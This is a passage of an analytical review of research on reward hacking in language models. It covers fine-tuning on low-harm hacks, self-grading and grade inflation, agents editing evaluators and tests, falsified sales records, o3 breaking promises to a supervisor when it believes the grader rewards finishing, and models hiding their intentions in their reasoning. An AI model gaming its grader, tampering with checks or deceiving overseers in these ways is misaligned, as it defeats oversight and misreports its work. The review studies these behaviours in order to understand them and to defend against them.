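Two-thirds of GPT-4.1's replies showed no sign of role-play, though a model can hold a belief without writing it down. The email task shows that the prohibition doesn't fully answer the objection. In one reply, GPT-4.1 recognised that the company's policy forbade the subject line, then decided that ethics fell outside the simulated reward and that its instructions were to maximise reward, although the prompt hadn't told it to do so.

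Models react differently when they suspect a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to say that it should behave ethically, and it rarely hacked. Gemini 3 Pro often reasoned that simulated harm didn't matter and that the task called for reward. Without any fine-tuning by Dunn, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini each hacked more than half of the serious-harm tasks that had a check. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 each hacked fewer than 10% of them. Dunn thinks the low rates are partly due to developers' efforts to reduce hacking, but some models may also have behaved well because they noticed the test.

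Role-play can explain why GPT-4.1 hacked 28% of the serious tasks before training. It can explain the increase to 78% only if role-play became more common after fine-tuning. The hack examples may have caused this by teaching GPT-4.1 to play a reward maximiser when given this type of prompt. The control with GPT-4.1-mini shows that honest examples don't teach this, but it doesn't rule out that the hacks do. The fine-tuned models write no reasoning, so their replies can't show whether they are role-playing.

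A model that had only learned to play a part should return to its old behaviour on tasks that don't describe their scoring or mention RL, but Dunn didn't include any such tasks. Changing only the label on the score is another way to test whether a model is responding to reward or to the style of the prompt.

### How far the result carries

The training and test tasks differ in how much harm the hack does, but they have the same structure and come from the same process. A model could use one procedure for all of them, reading how the score works, finding the commands that raise it and ignoring the rules. The result shows that this procedure carries over to more harmful hacks, and that GPT-4.1's existing safety training didn't prevent this very well. It doesn't show that a model trained on these tasks would hack in an ordinary conversation or a long coding project. Dunn acknowledges that real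 use may differ more from training than these tests did, which could prevent the hacking from spreading.

The size of Dunn's effect may also depend on the choice of model, as EleutherAI's results with GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 did.

Dunn also warns that small-scale imitation is a poor stand-in for the RL that developers use. The difference may be small for these tasks, because the untrained GPT-4.1 already hacked about a quarter of the serious ones, which would have given RL plenty to reinforce. It would matter more on tasks where the model almost never hacks. Dunn suggests expert iteration, the method of the 2024 study, as an easy next step, partly because it would bring back the written reasoning that his training left out.

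Imitation still matters for real training because hacks can leak into supervised data. In *Countdown-Code*, models learned to hack when hacks made up only 1% of that data. Dunn's training data had a much higher share of hacks, so it doesn't show how few would lead models from minor hacks to serious harm.

Other evidence of escalation is much weaker than a rate of 78% would suggest. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, rates the evidence on reward hacking as a consistent but weak positive signal. It cites a study in which models trained on an artificial series of increasingly gameable tasks progressed from simple gaming to rewriting their own reward functions in less than 1% of cases. Dunn suggests that his rates are higher because his tasks are more varied, or because he trained on ready-made hacks. His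 prompts probably also contribute, because they contain everything a model needs to work out the hack, while a model that rewrites its own reward function has to discover that it can.

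## Whether models raise their own scores when they control them

A low rate of tampering may only mean that a model never found the scoring code. Some researchers avoid this problem by letting a model grade its own work or by leaving the score where the model can change it. Their studies can show whether models take unearned reward when they easily can. But most of these studies use models that haven't been trained on harmless hacks, so they can't show whether such training makes models more willing to do this.

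### When controlling the reward beats doing the task

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) worked out when an agent gets more reward by controlling its reward than by doing its task. They call controlling the reward instead of doing the task *wireheading*, after experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains.

Their proof assumes that reward runs from 0 to 1 and that the agent always has some action that makes the measured reward 1. It also assumes that honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1. An agent that manipulates its reward at every step collects 1 each time. If it discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the total is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Now suppose that the agent does one step of honest work. It earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ for that step, and everything afterwards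 is worth at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

So manipulation always earns more reward than honest work, however far ahead the agent looks. The agent gives up at least 0.8 with each honest step if honest work earns 0.2 on average, but the loss may be as low as 0.05 if honest work earns 0.95.

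This describes the best policy, which a model may never learn if it doesn't try manipulation during training. The assumptions also leave out any chance that someone catches and penalises the agent.

Self-grading is the simplest way to meet these conditions. The model writes an answer and grades it, and the grade is the reward. The answer itself has no effect on the reward, so nonsense gets the same reward as a good answer if both are given full marks. Training pushes the grade up but does nothing to keep the answers good.

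### Grade inflation

Africa and Ting tested this with RL on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The tasks were judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In one condition, the model's grade for its own answer set its reward. In another, the model graded itself in the same way, but an external check set its reward instead. A control model received the external reward and didn't grade itself.

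The researchers measured *grade inflation*, the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. In an invented example, a model grades its four summaries 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9, and an external check scores them 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The averages are 0.9 and 0.3, so inflation is 0.6. If a second model, whose grades never affected its reward, has an average self-grade of 0.7 and the same accuracy, its inflation is 0.4. Control over the reward then accounts for the 0.2 difference. Inflation can also rise because accuracy falls. If the first model gave the same grades but its accuracy fell to 0.1, its inflation would be 0.8.

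In the experiment, inflation on summaries was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the control model. Inflation on film reviews was lower, at about 0.20. When the grade did not affect the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries but near zero or negative on film reviews and arithmetic.

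The two self-grading conditions used the same prompts, so control over the reward explains the difference between 0.92 and 0.55. But part of that difference may come from worse summaries. If the model whose grades didn't count was about as accurate as the control model, its average self-grade was about 0.75, compared with 0.97 for the model whose grades did count. Higher grades would then explain about 0.22 of the difference, and worse summaries about 0.15.

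The 0.55 that Africa and Ting interpret as overconfidence may partly reflect how they measured accuracy. They scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a model could sincerely rate its summary at 0.75 and still seem to inflate its grade. The film reviews are a cleaner case because each answer is either right or wrong.

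Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. The researchers suggest that capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as separate sources of reward that add up. But correct answers earned no reward in this condition. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and training didn't remove that skill.

Neither model had earlier training on harmless hacks. The RL rewarded high self-grades directly, so the result is that models learn to inflate their grades when training rewards it. This is the claim about familiar hacks. Africa and Ting didn't test whether a model that inflated its grades on summaries would also do so on arithmetic. To address the wider question, researchers could fine-tune one copy of Llama on padded poems and another on honest poems, then compare how the two grade their own summaries before those grades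 affect any reward.

Models that grade themselves don't always inflate their scores. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) had Qwen3-32B grade its own answers during RL. The model's score on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical questions, kept rising, and its grading didn't get worse. This is likely because the training reinforced only the answers. Africa and Ting's updates covered both the answer and the grade, so a high grade also reinforced giving high grades.

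A model can also raise its own reward without writing down a score. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), an answer's reward depended on whether it matched the majority of the model's own answers. With extended training, this reward suddenly jumped and accuracy on held-out questions collapsed. The model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The paper calls this reward hacking, but rewarding agreement could produce this behavior without the model considering how its score worked.

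### A score field the model can change

A model that grades its own work is doing something its developer asked for, so changing a score that belongs to the grading system is a clearer case of taking unearned reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper from a team led by Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, includes a game in which a model can change such a score.

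IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a game in which models submitted solutions to coding problems inside a JSON object, a block of text with named fields. The simulated grading system also left a score field exposed, so a model could get a high reward by altering the field without solving the problem. The article says models consistently exploit such weaknesses, but it gives no rate for this game and doesn't compare how models with and without earlier training on harmless hacks behaved in it.

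Another game resembles Africa and Ting's experiment but adds occasional audits. The model answers a question and reports whether its answer is correct. When audits were infrequent, models learned to report that their answers were correct whether or not they were.

A simple calculation with invented payoffs shows why the frequency matters. Suppose a false claim earns 1 if nobody checks it and costs a penalty $P$ if somebody does, while admitting a wrong answer earns 0. If the chance of an audit is $a$, a false claim pays on average when

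$$(1-a) - aP > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad a < \frac{1}{1+P}$$

With a penalty of 1, false claims raise a model's expected score unless audits cover at least half of the answers. With a penalty of 9, auditing a tenth of them is enough to remove the gain. With audits, manipulation doesn't always earn the maximum score, as Africa and Ting assume it does, so a model can control its score and still do better by being honest.

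In the two remaining games, models learned to copy text to score well on a word-overlap measure, and to refuse harmful requests only when the requests looked like tests. IBM Research reports that models found the self-grading and refusal exploits by chance, and RL then amplified them. This fits the feedback argument's account of how hacks start, but it doesn't show that an earlier hack made models more likely to find these exploits.

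Chen's team also tested whether a model that had learned one exploit would use another, or discover it sooner. This addresses the question more directly than the self-grading experiments do, because the model is trained on one hack and then tested on a different one. IBM Research calls the exploits general skills that transfer to new tasks. Chen's team is more cautious in its abstract, describing the transfer as "structured but limited". That is the safer reading, and it is more consistent with a model that has learned some related strategies than with one that pursues reward everywhere.

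The games also differ in how harmless they are, since learning to comply with harmful requests might hurt people and copying text into a summary doesn't. The most useful comparison for this question would be between a model that had learned only to copy text and an untrained one, with the score field exposed to both. IBM Research reports transfer in general terms and doesn't report that comparison separately.

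The team compared exploits learned by RL with exploits that a student model learned by imitating a teacher that already cheated. The student picked up the exploits, but in several cases those learned through RL were more persistent. Dunn's evidence that low-harm hacks lead to high-harm ones comes from imitation, so it may understate how long the effects of RL would last.

### Agents that can edit their grader

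Coding agents often work in a folder that also contains the code that scores them. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave two small open-weight models a set of machine learning tasks and asked them to improve a reported metric. In half of the episodes, the agents tried to change the code that computed or reported the metric. No tampering succeeded when the score was computed from a clean copy of the code that the agents couldn't access.

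The rate of one half is probably a poor estimate of the models' willingness to raise their own scores. It was the same for both models, although one was about six times the size of the other. Each model ran with two agent designs in equal numbers, so the rate would be exactly half if one design always edited the evaluation code and the other never did. Any edit that changed how the script computed or reported the metric also counted as an attempt, so a small model that rewrites every file it sees would appear to be cheating deliberately. Atinafu and Cohen didn't train the models on hacks beforehand.

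*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests stronger models on tasks that an agent can complete honestly. Its 13 models had no hacking stage added to their training either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never hacked the standard tasks, while OpenAI's o3 did so 11.8% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 0.6%, and R1-Zero 13.9%. Tampering, which includes editing a verifier or a scoring script, was one of six kinds of exploit and the most common for o3. In one case of tampering, a model reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve its reported speedup without making the code much faster.

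Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, and left the opportunities to cheat unchanged. The median successful honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and hacking rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from zero to 1.8%, although an increase that small in a single model could be chance. This fits Africa and Ting's condition, because honest work scores lower on average as a task gets harder, which makes a guaranteed score more attractive. Researchers who test only on easy tasks could therefore miss an effect of harmless hacks.

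Protecting the evaluation code, restricting file access and checking the steps reduced hacking from 6.5% to 0.8% across the models, with almost no change in how often they completed tasks. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers gave models write access to the evaluator during RL to study how hacking develops. They note that developers don't typically set up production coding systems this way, and that restricting an agent's permissions is generally simpler than changing the model. A high tampering rate in such an experiment therefore overstates how often a deployed model would tamper, though it may still indicate what the model would do with that access.

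RL can quickly teach a model to tamper when it has that kind of access. *Countdown-Code* describes work in which o3-mini could edit both its program and the tests. The model first learned to rewrite grading scripts and override verification functions. Under stronger training pressure, it learned to hide its intentions in its reasoning while it kept hacking. As in the self-grading experiment, training rewarded the tampering.

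### Taking points that are on offer

A model can take credit it hasn't earned without changing its score directly. The 2026 suite by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues has eight settings that offer unearned credit.

| Setting | Unearned way to score highly |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sending the link for rating its work more often to friendly customers |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article that is missing |
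| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Coding, easy | Passing a faulty test that a correct program should fail |
| Coding, hard | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice: revealing score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will get the most points |
| Multiple choice: reward action | Choosing a misaligned action because it earns a high reward |

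The two multiple-choice tests, lightly adapted from the 2024 datasets, require almost no skill, so a model that rarely raises its own score on them is probably unwilling to, rather than unable. A high rate is harder to interpret, because the model could take the prompt as an instruction to raise its score.

The sales test comes closer to letting a model enter its own score. The model plays a sales representative who is $45,000 short of a quarterly quota on the last day. The only valid sale is worth about $30,000. The others break a rule, for example because the discount is too large or the customer's chief executive hasn't given final approval. A spreadsheet adds up whatever the model records and displays a message that it can do better until the total meets the quota. No grader checks the entries, so the model can meet the quota by recording a sale that didn't happen or shouldn't count.

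The frontier models, all released in 2025, had the highest average rates on the easy coding problems, the wrong-answer test and the sales test. Grok 4 gamed its tasks most often, and the two Claude models did so least often.

When the researchers told models not to use the relevant exploit, gaming rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming dropped almost to zero on the sales test and fell less on the coding tests. The original sales prompt made the quota the top priority and only advised against some of the invalid sales, so many models may have thought that a borderline sale was acceptable. A model determined to get a high score would have had less reason to stop when told to.

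Giving models an honest alternative also helped in some settings. When models could skip an impossible data entry task, the rate of invented summaries fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for all the others. Some of the earlier fabrication therefore probably came from models that treated a submission as required. A study of harmless hacks should offer a similar option, or it may count this kind of compliance as willingness to take unearned reward.

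The researchers then compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after RL on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the model gamed its tasks more often after RL, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. For example, a model that gamed 10% of its tasks before RL would game about 13% after a 32% increase and 27% after a 170% increase.

The increase was smallest for OLMo 3, which is a poor baseline because it had already learned to imitate the reasoning of two RL-trained models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The next smallest increase, 56%, was for DeepSeek V3 and R1. The other pairs were Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, and Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B. On average, the rate rose by 301% on the coding tests but only 43% on the others, which include both multiple-choice tests and the sales test. These other tests are the closest to taking unearned credit in ordinary work.

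None of these pairs had a separate stage of training on harmless hacks. All had ordinary RL on mathematics and coding, and some also had RL on broader tasks scored by another model. The graders may have rewarded some hacks, but outside researchers can't see which. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of exploits reinforced in training from that of the reasoning style RL teaches. Greater skill also contributes.

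More reasoning didn't reliably make models more honest. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more at high effort, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. But both Claude models had their highest rate, or tied for it, with no reasoning. Together, these results only weakly support the idea that reasoning about the grader drives the behaviour.

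### Tampering after feedback in one conversation

In 2024, McKee-Reid and colleagues tested whether models would tamper once they saw their scores, without changing the models. They gave OpenAI models a task, showed them the reward and asked them to reflect on how to improve before the next attempt, all within one context.

In the checklist task, a model could succeed only by making unfinished preparations for an expensive experiment look complete. On single attempts, GPT-4o did this 0.2% of the time, and GPT-4o mini never did it in more than 10,000 attempts. With reflection, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 2% of its runs, and the most successful model succeeded in 97%.

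Repeated attempts alone can't explain a rate that high. A model with a 1% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts would succeed at least once in only about 10% of runs. The models used the reward to work out what it measured. More capable models also succeeded more often, which suggests that the low single-attempt rates came partly from failing to discover the strategy.

Yet reflection never led a model to edit its own reward function. In the task that tested this, the user asked how many training episodes had taken place, and no file contained the answer. The folder held a reward function and a test that checked whether anyone had changed it. A model had to rewrite the function to score, and also change the test to avoid detection. The models would falsify evidence when the score depended on it, but changing the scoring rule was further from what the user had asked for and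 took more exploration.

These results came from models with no extra training on hacks, so they weaken any claim that a model has to practise harmless hacks before it will falsify evidence. They also make any effect of such training harder to detect, because if the original model already cheats in most runs once it sees its score, the training can't raise the rate much.

In an experiment much closer to the question, McKee-Reid and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on successful hacks from a series of tasks. The series began with agreeing with a user's philosophical views and praising bad poems, and ended with two versions of the checklist task. This training led the model to occasionally edit the reward function in two of the three runs with reflection. The model made no such edits in the three runs without reflection, but two of those stopped early because it found too few hacks to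 train on.

GPT-4o mini never tampered in 10,240 single attempts before fine-tuning, so its original rate was probably below about 0.03%. The researchers tested each fine-tuned version on 1,024 attempts, so a single success would give a rate of about 0.1%. The training may have raised the rate, but tampering remained very rare. The checklist tasks also taught models to mislead a user about an expensive experiment, so any increase can't be attributed to the harmless hacks alone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports that neither retraining against gaming nor harmlessness training eliminated the tampering in the earlier study that supplied these tasks.

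## Whether behaviour follows what the model believes is rewarded

Counting hacks shows how often a model takes unearned reward but not why. Two models can overwrite test files equally often across any number of similar tasks, one out of habit and the other because it believes the tests decide its reward.

As with the winter poem, when the two models believe that the grader wants something else, only the reward-seeker changes its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues based their July 2026 measure of reward-seeking on this difference. The measure also works on a reward-seeker that never hacks, since that model's behaviour would still change with its beliefs about the grader.

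### Planting a belief about the grader

The simplest way to change a model's belief about what is rewarded is to state it in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues did this by adding a note to simple programming requests, which said that the grader preferred one coding style and somebody else preferred the opposite. Models often ignored the note unless the prompt also told them to think about it. With the note in the user's message, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. When the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden bug, those figures fell to −9 and −5. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the conflict as a trap in its reasoning. A model that does this picks what it thinks the tester wants, so its choice doesn't show what it would do if it believed the note.

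They therefore planted the belief through synthetic document fine-tuning, so that the prompt contains no stated conflict for the model to notice. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a feature of code that has two exclusive forms, neither of them better. One example is whether a Python program builds a list with a *list comprehension*, a compact one-line form, or with an ordinary loop. The other two features were single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or stopping at once.
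2. Choose an authority to oppose the grader. The researchers used the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European Union law.
3. Write documents in which the grader prefers one form and the opposing authority prefers the other. There are about 4,600 for each side, in formats such as blog posts, memos and news articles.
4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
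5. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each form appears.

In one of the documents, an engineer records a video review of a colleague's code and asks her to replace her loops with comprehensions, because OpenAI's graders reward those. The documents describe what the authorities want but never how an AI system responds, because a model could otherwise copy the behaviour it had read about. This may have happened in the 2025 Anthropic study, where some documents described a Claude that seeks reward.

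Early on, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model wrote comprehensions, reasoning that the leadership must want to comply with the law. The researchers call this *belief transfer*. An honest model could likewise infer that users must like whatever the grader rewards. The opposing authority prevents this. If the documents say that the user wants the opposite of what the grader rewards, the model can't make that inference and has to choose between them.

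### The formula and an example

Let $f$ be the feature, $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing authority. $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often $f$ appears in the code of the copy that believes the grader wants $f$ and the opponent wants the alternative. The grader gap is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose each copy writes 100 short programs. The copy that believes the grader wants comprehensions and the leadership wants loops uses comprehensions in 93 of them, and the copy with the opposite beliefs uses them in 7, so the gap is 86 percentage points. A model that always does what it believes the leadership wants would have a negative gap, and one that uses comprehensions 90% of the time whatever it believes would have a gap of zero.

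A simple model of the choice shows what the 86 points measure. Suppose the model follows the grader in a share $g$ of its programs, follows the opponent in a share $d$, and otherwise writes out of habit, using comprehensions with probability $h$. Then

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) = g + (1-g-d)\,h, \qquad R(G_{\neg f}, D_f) = d + (1-g-d)\,h$$

The habit cancels, so the gap is $g - d$, which is how much more often the model follows the grader than the opponent. The invented rates of 93% and 7% fit $g = 0.88$, $d = 0.02$ and $h = 0.5$. A gap near zero could mean that the model ignores both or follows both equally often.

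Højmark and colleagues often report the gap in log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$ for the first copy minus the same quantity for the second. Log-odds give more weight to changes in features that a model almost never or almost always uses. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 48% to 52% are both 4 percentage points, but the first is about 1.65 in log-odds and the second only 0.16.

### Models trained to please a known authority

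Nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model tries to please, so there is no correct answer to check the gap against. The researchers therefore made three versions of GPT-OSS 120b that each favoured one authority: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. They instructed the model to serve that authority in tasks where the three wanted different things, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that the preference seemed to be its own, and fine-tuned it on the result.

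On short Python tasks, every version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over the users. The other two versions' gaps favoured other authorities, so the method does not point to the grader every time.

On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original GPT-OSS 120b already favoured the grader, and the researchers think this training was too weak to overcome that. But the training moved the gap towards the users on all four sets. This is a reason to trust a change in the gap more than its size. Documents about one authority might be more believable than documents about another. That would shift every gap, but it can't explain why a gap grows from one version of a model to another.

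The researchers acknowledge that a small amount of fine-tuning on examples probably teaches a fairly shallow preference, so detecting it doesn't guarantee that the method would detect a preference that developed over a long RL run.

### The gap over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then measured four saved versions from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 with RL to be more capable, without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of the three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks and looked only at coding style.

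On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest version of the model to the latest against all three opponents. The estimated probability that it had grown was above 99.9% in each case. Pairs that left out the grader, such as users against EU law, changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to any authority it had read about. The trend was clear on the short Python tasks but mixed on two of the original four sets, including one of ordinary programming exercises, which may be closest to real work.

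The main rival explanation is that the later versions might have followed the grader simply because they remembered it more often, since they mentioned the planted facts more often in their reasoning. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the facts correctly, and the gap still grew. However, this left very little data from the earliest version, with at most 1.1% of its answers on each of the ten added sets of tasks and none on several. It is also unclear whether memory is a separate explanation, because the planted facts that the models recalled were almost always about the grader, and a reward-seeker would be expected to think of the grader unprompted.

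This was a single run of one family of models, and it wasn't deliberate training on hacks. It suggests that ordinary RL can increase reward-seeking, so if a model that learned to hack through RL seeks reward more, the RL itself may be partly responsible.

### When honesty depends on the grader

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also planted beliefs about honesty. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version swaps these preferences.

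The main test is a coding task in which the model needs a restricted editing tool. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it won't use the tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking its promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
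| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make it less honest than before. The opposite belief made it keep its word, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task done. The early version broke its promise less often under both beliefs than it had originally. The researchers suspect that reading so many documents about honesty made it more honest in general.

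In one published example, the late version recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that unit tests would decide the grade, made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this example because it was clear, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

The pattern also appeared in a second test, where the model suffers some harm unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. This test is closer to taking unearned reward, because the model changes a record that somebody else relies on. The two beliefs made little difference to the early version and a large difference to the late one. A model like the late version could pass an honesty test because it believes the grader is checking for honesty, then falsify a record when it believes otherwise.

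### What training on hacks did to the gap

The result most relevant to hack training comes from two models that Redwood Research supplied, versions of GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned through RL to cheat on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues hadn't trained these models, so they could use them as an independent test. They gave each cheating model and its original version the same documents, then measured how often each used list comprehensions on the short Python tasks.

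| Model | Opponent of the grader | Gap before hack training | Gap after hack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120b | Average of all three | 33 points | 86 points |
| GPT-OSS 120b | Users | 29 points | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Average of all three | 2 points | 15 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users | 0 points | 7 points |

After hack training, GPT-OSS's choice between two harmless coding styles depended almost entirely on which one it believed the grader wanted. The documents didn't mention any of the exploits from its training, and writing a list comprehension doesn't cheat a test. Learning only to overwrite test files would not explain a change in how the model builds lists. The researchers conclude that the two hack-trained models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader.

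The other two style features showed the same trend on the short tasks. On the other three sets of tasks, the hackers' gaps were generally larger than the originals', but Kimi's were small or negative on the promise-breaking task, with wide margins of error.

The researchers checked that fine-tuning on the documents hadn't erased the hacking. They gave the models a coding task with one test that a correct program can't pass. After this fine-tuning, the GPT-OSS hacker still got past that test 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original model. It now edited the test file no more often than the original did, and instead wrote programs that returned the wrong answer the test required. The Kimi hacker edited the test file 13% of the time, while the original Kimi never did.

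Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain GPT-OSS's 53-point rise. Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy, but when the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed within 4 points of each other. The five runs shared most of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger, though hardly large enough to explain a 53-point rise. Run-to-run variation is a bigger concern for Kimi's 13-point rise.

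Kimi's result could also understate its reward-seeking. The Kimi hacker answered direct questions about the grader's preferences almost perfectly, so it had learned the planted facts. But its written reasoning on the promise-breaking task mentioned them in about 1% of answers or fewer, so it may not have used them. The invented documents also concern OpenAI, whose leadership has no special standing for a model from another company. The researchers had to adjust their method extensively before it worked reliably, and they warn that a small gap in a new model could mean either little reward-seeking or a poorly adapted method.

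As in Yudelson and Ivanov's study, no comparison model had the same RL with secured graders. The gap also grew during o3's ordinary RL, so some of the increase in GPT-OSS may come from RL on coding tasks in general.

The reported gaps for the two hackers also all involve the grader. In the o3 run, pairs without the grader showed that the change was specific to it. Without such pairs for the hackers, hack training might have made GPT-OSS more responsive to everything in the documents. For example, if $g$ was 0.40 and $d$ was 0.07 before training, doubling both would double the gap from 33 to 66 points without changing the model's relative preference. Scaling both by the same factor can't fully explain a gap of 86 points, because $g$ would have to exceed 1, but it could explain part of the increase.

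### How this fits the verdict that no general drive was learned

The models are probably the same, and if so, a rise from 33 to 86 points seems to contradict Yudelson and Ivanov's conclusion. Both pairs of models started from GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, and Aghyad Deeb, who designed several of Yudelson and Ivanov's tests, also answered the researchers' questions about Redwood's models. However, Højmark and colleagues describe models that got around their tasks by editing test files, a narrower set of hacks than Yudelson and Ivanov report.

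Both findings could be right even if the models are the same, because only one kind of test requires exploration. In the maze and number-guessing tests, a model had to explore to find out how to earn reward, and the models seldom explored enough. The documents give the model a belief about what earns reward, so it only has to act on that belief.

Acting on the belief also costs almost nothing. Suppose a model attaches a weight $w$ to pleasing the grader, and following the grader's preference brings a benefit $b$ at a cost $c$ in extra work or broken rules. It follows the preference when

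$$w\,b > c$$

A comprehension takes no more effort than a loop, so $c$ is close to zero and even a tiny $w$ is enough to decide the choice. The same model might not search a maze for a hidden reward function, where $c$ is larger and the benefit uncertain. The 86-point gap shows that GPT-OSS's choice consistently follows its belief about the grader, but not how much the model would give up to please the grader, since even a weak drive could produce a gap that large.

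The finding counts against the narrowest version of the toolkit view, in which the models learned only exploits, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had no interest in graders. According to Højmark and colleagues, Redwood's impression was that GPT-OSS learned to seek reward faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more explicitly. This matches the difference in the gaps, but it is an informal impression of two models, and the researchers call the agreement mild evidence.

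If "general" means everywhere, most of the toolkit view could still be right. The gap was measured on programming tasks, and most of the hack training used them too, so GPT-OSS may pay attention to graders when it writes code and ignore them elsewhere. Kimi's small gaps fit the toolkit view as it stands.

To help settle how strong the drive is, researchers could make the models believe that the grader rewards breaking a promise, as they did with o3, and see whether the hackers break their promises more often than the original models do. The study gave the hackers the promise-breaking task only to measure their coding style.

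### A stray grading note

An earlier experiment on the o3 run used a simpler method, putting information about the grader in the prompt. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* asks a model for a number and adds what looks like a leftover grading note that rewards the opposite of what the user wants. If the user asks for an even number, for example, the note rewards an odd one. The experiment measures how often the model follows the note.

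One objection is that a model may use any hint this conspicuous. The note is the only unusual thing in a very short prompt, so a model could reasonably assume it is there for a reason. The same objection applies to the low-harm hacking study, where models may have been playing a role the prompt suggested.

The experiment tests this by changing the label on the number in the note. The model followed the note when the label was "reward", and as training went on it increasingly followed it for related labels such as "score" and "grade". It didn't follow the note when the label was "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". The notes were all equally conspicuous, so a model that used every conspicuous hint would have followed them all. The wording of the user's instructions affected how often the model followed the note, but the late version consistently followed it more often than the early version and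 the released o3. Conspicuousness can't explain that difference either, because the note was equally conspicuous to all three.

The labels don't rule out a subtler form of the objection, that the model was playing the part of a reward maximiser. A model doing this would also avoid a cost, because a cost is something to keep low. The result shows that the model understood what the note meant and responded to whether it offered something good, but not whether it was pursuing reward or acting out a story in which an AI pursues reward.

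Further variations make innocent explanations less likely. The late version still followed the note when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned, and sometimes followed it even after increasingly emphatic instructions not to. It also followed a note written in a deliberately obscure programming language, which it had to decode entirely in its reasoning, so it is unlikely to have been responding only to an obvious cue.

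Threats had a limited effect. When told what percentage of answers would be checked for obedience to the user, the model became somewhat more careful, but it still followed the note even when a check was almost certain. When told that a person would read its reasoning after any violation, it sometimes concluded that this was a bluff because there would be too many answers to read.

This last result shows how far the model would go, but also that it doubted what the prompt told it. That weakness led Højmark and colleagues to plant beliefs through documents. They also tried five other tests, including a version of the number test, that either put the grader's preference in the prompt or left the model to find it. The early o3 was more reward-seeking on two, the late o3 on two, and they tied on one. Such tests can detect that a model responds to a grader, but they are poor for comparing versions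 of a model.

Using documents to plant beliefs has a similar problem if models learn to recognise the planted beliefs. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected the planted facts were fake. They confirmed one case, in which a hack-trained model wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. A model could have doubts without writing them down, and the researchers expect the method to become less reliable as models get better at noticing planted facts.

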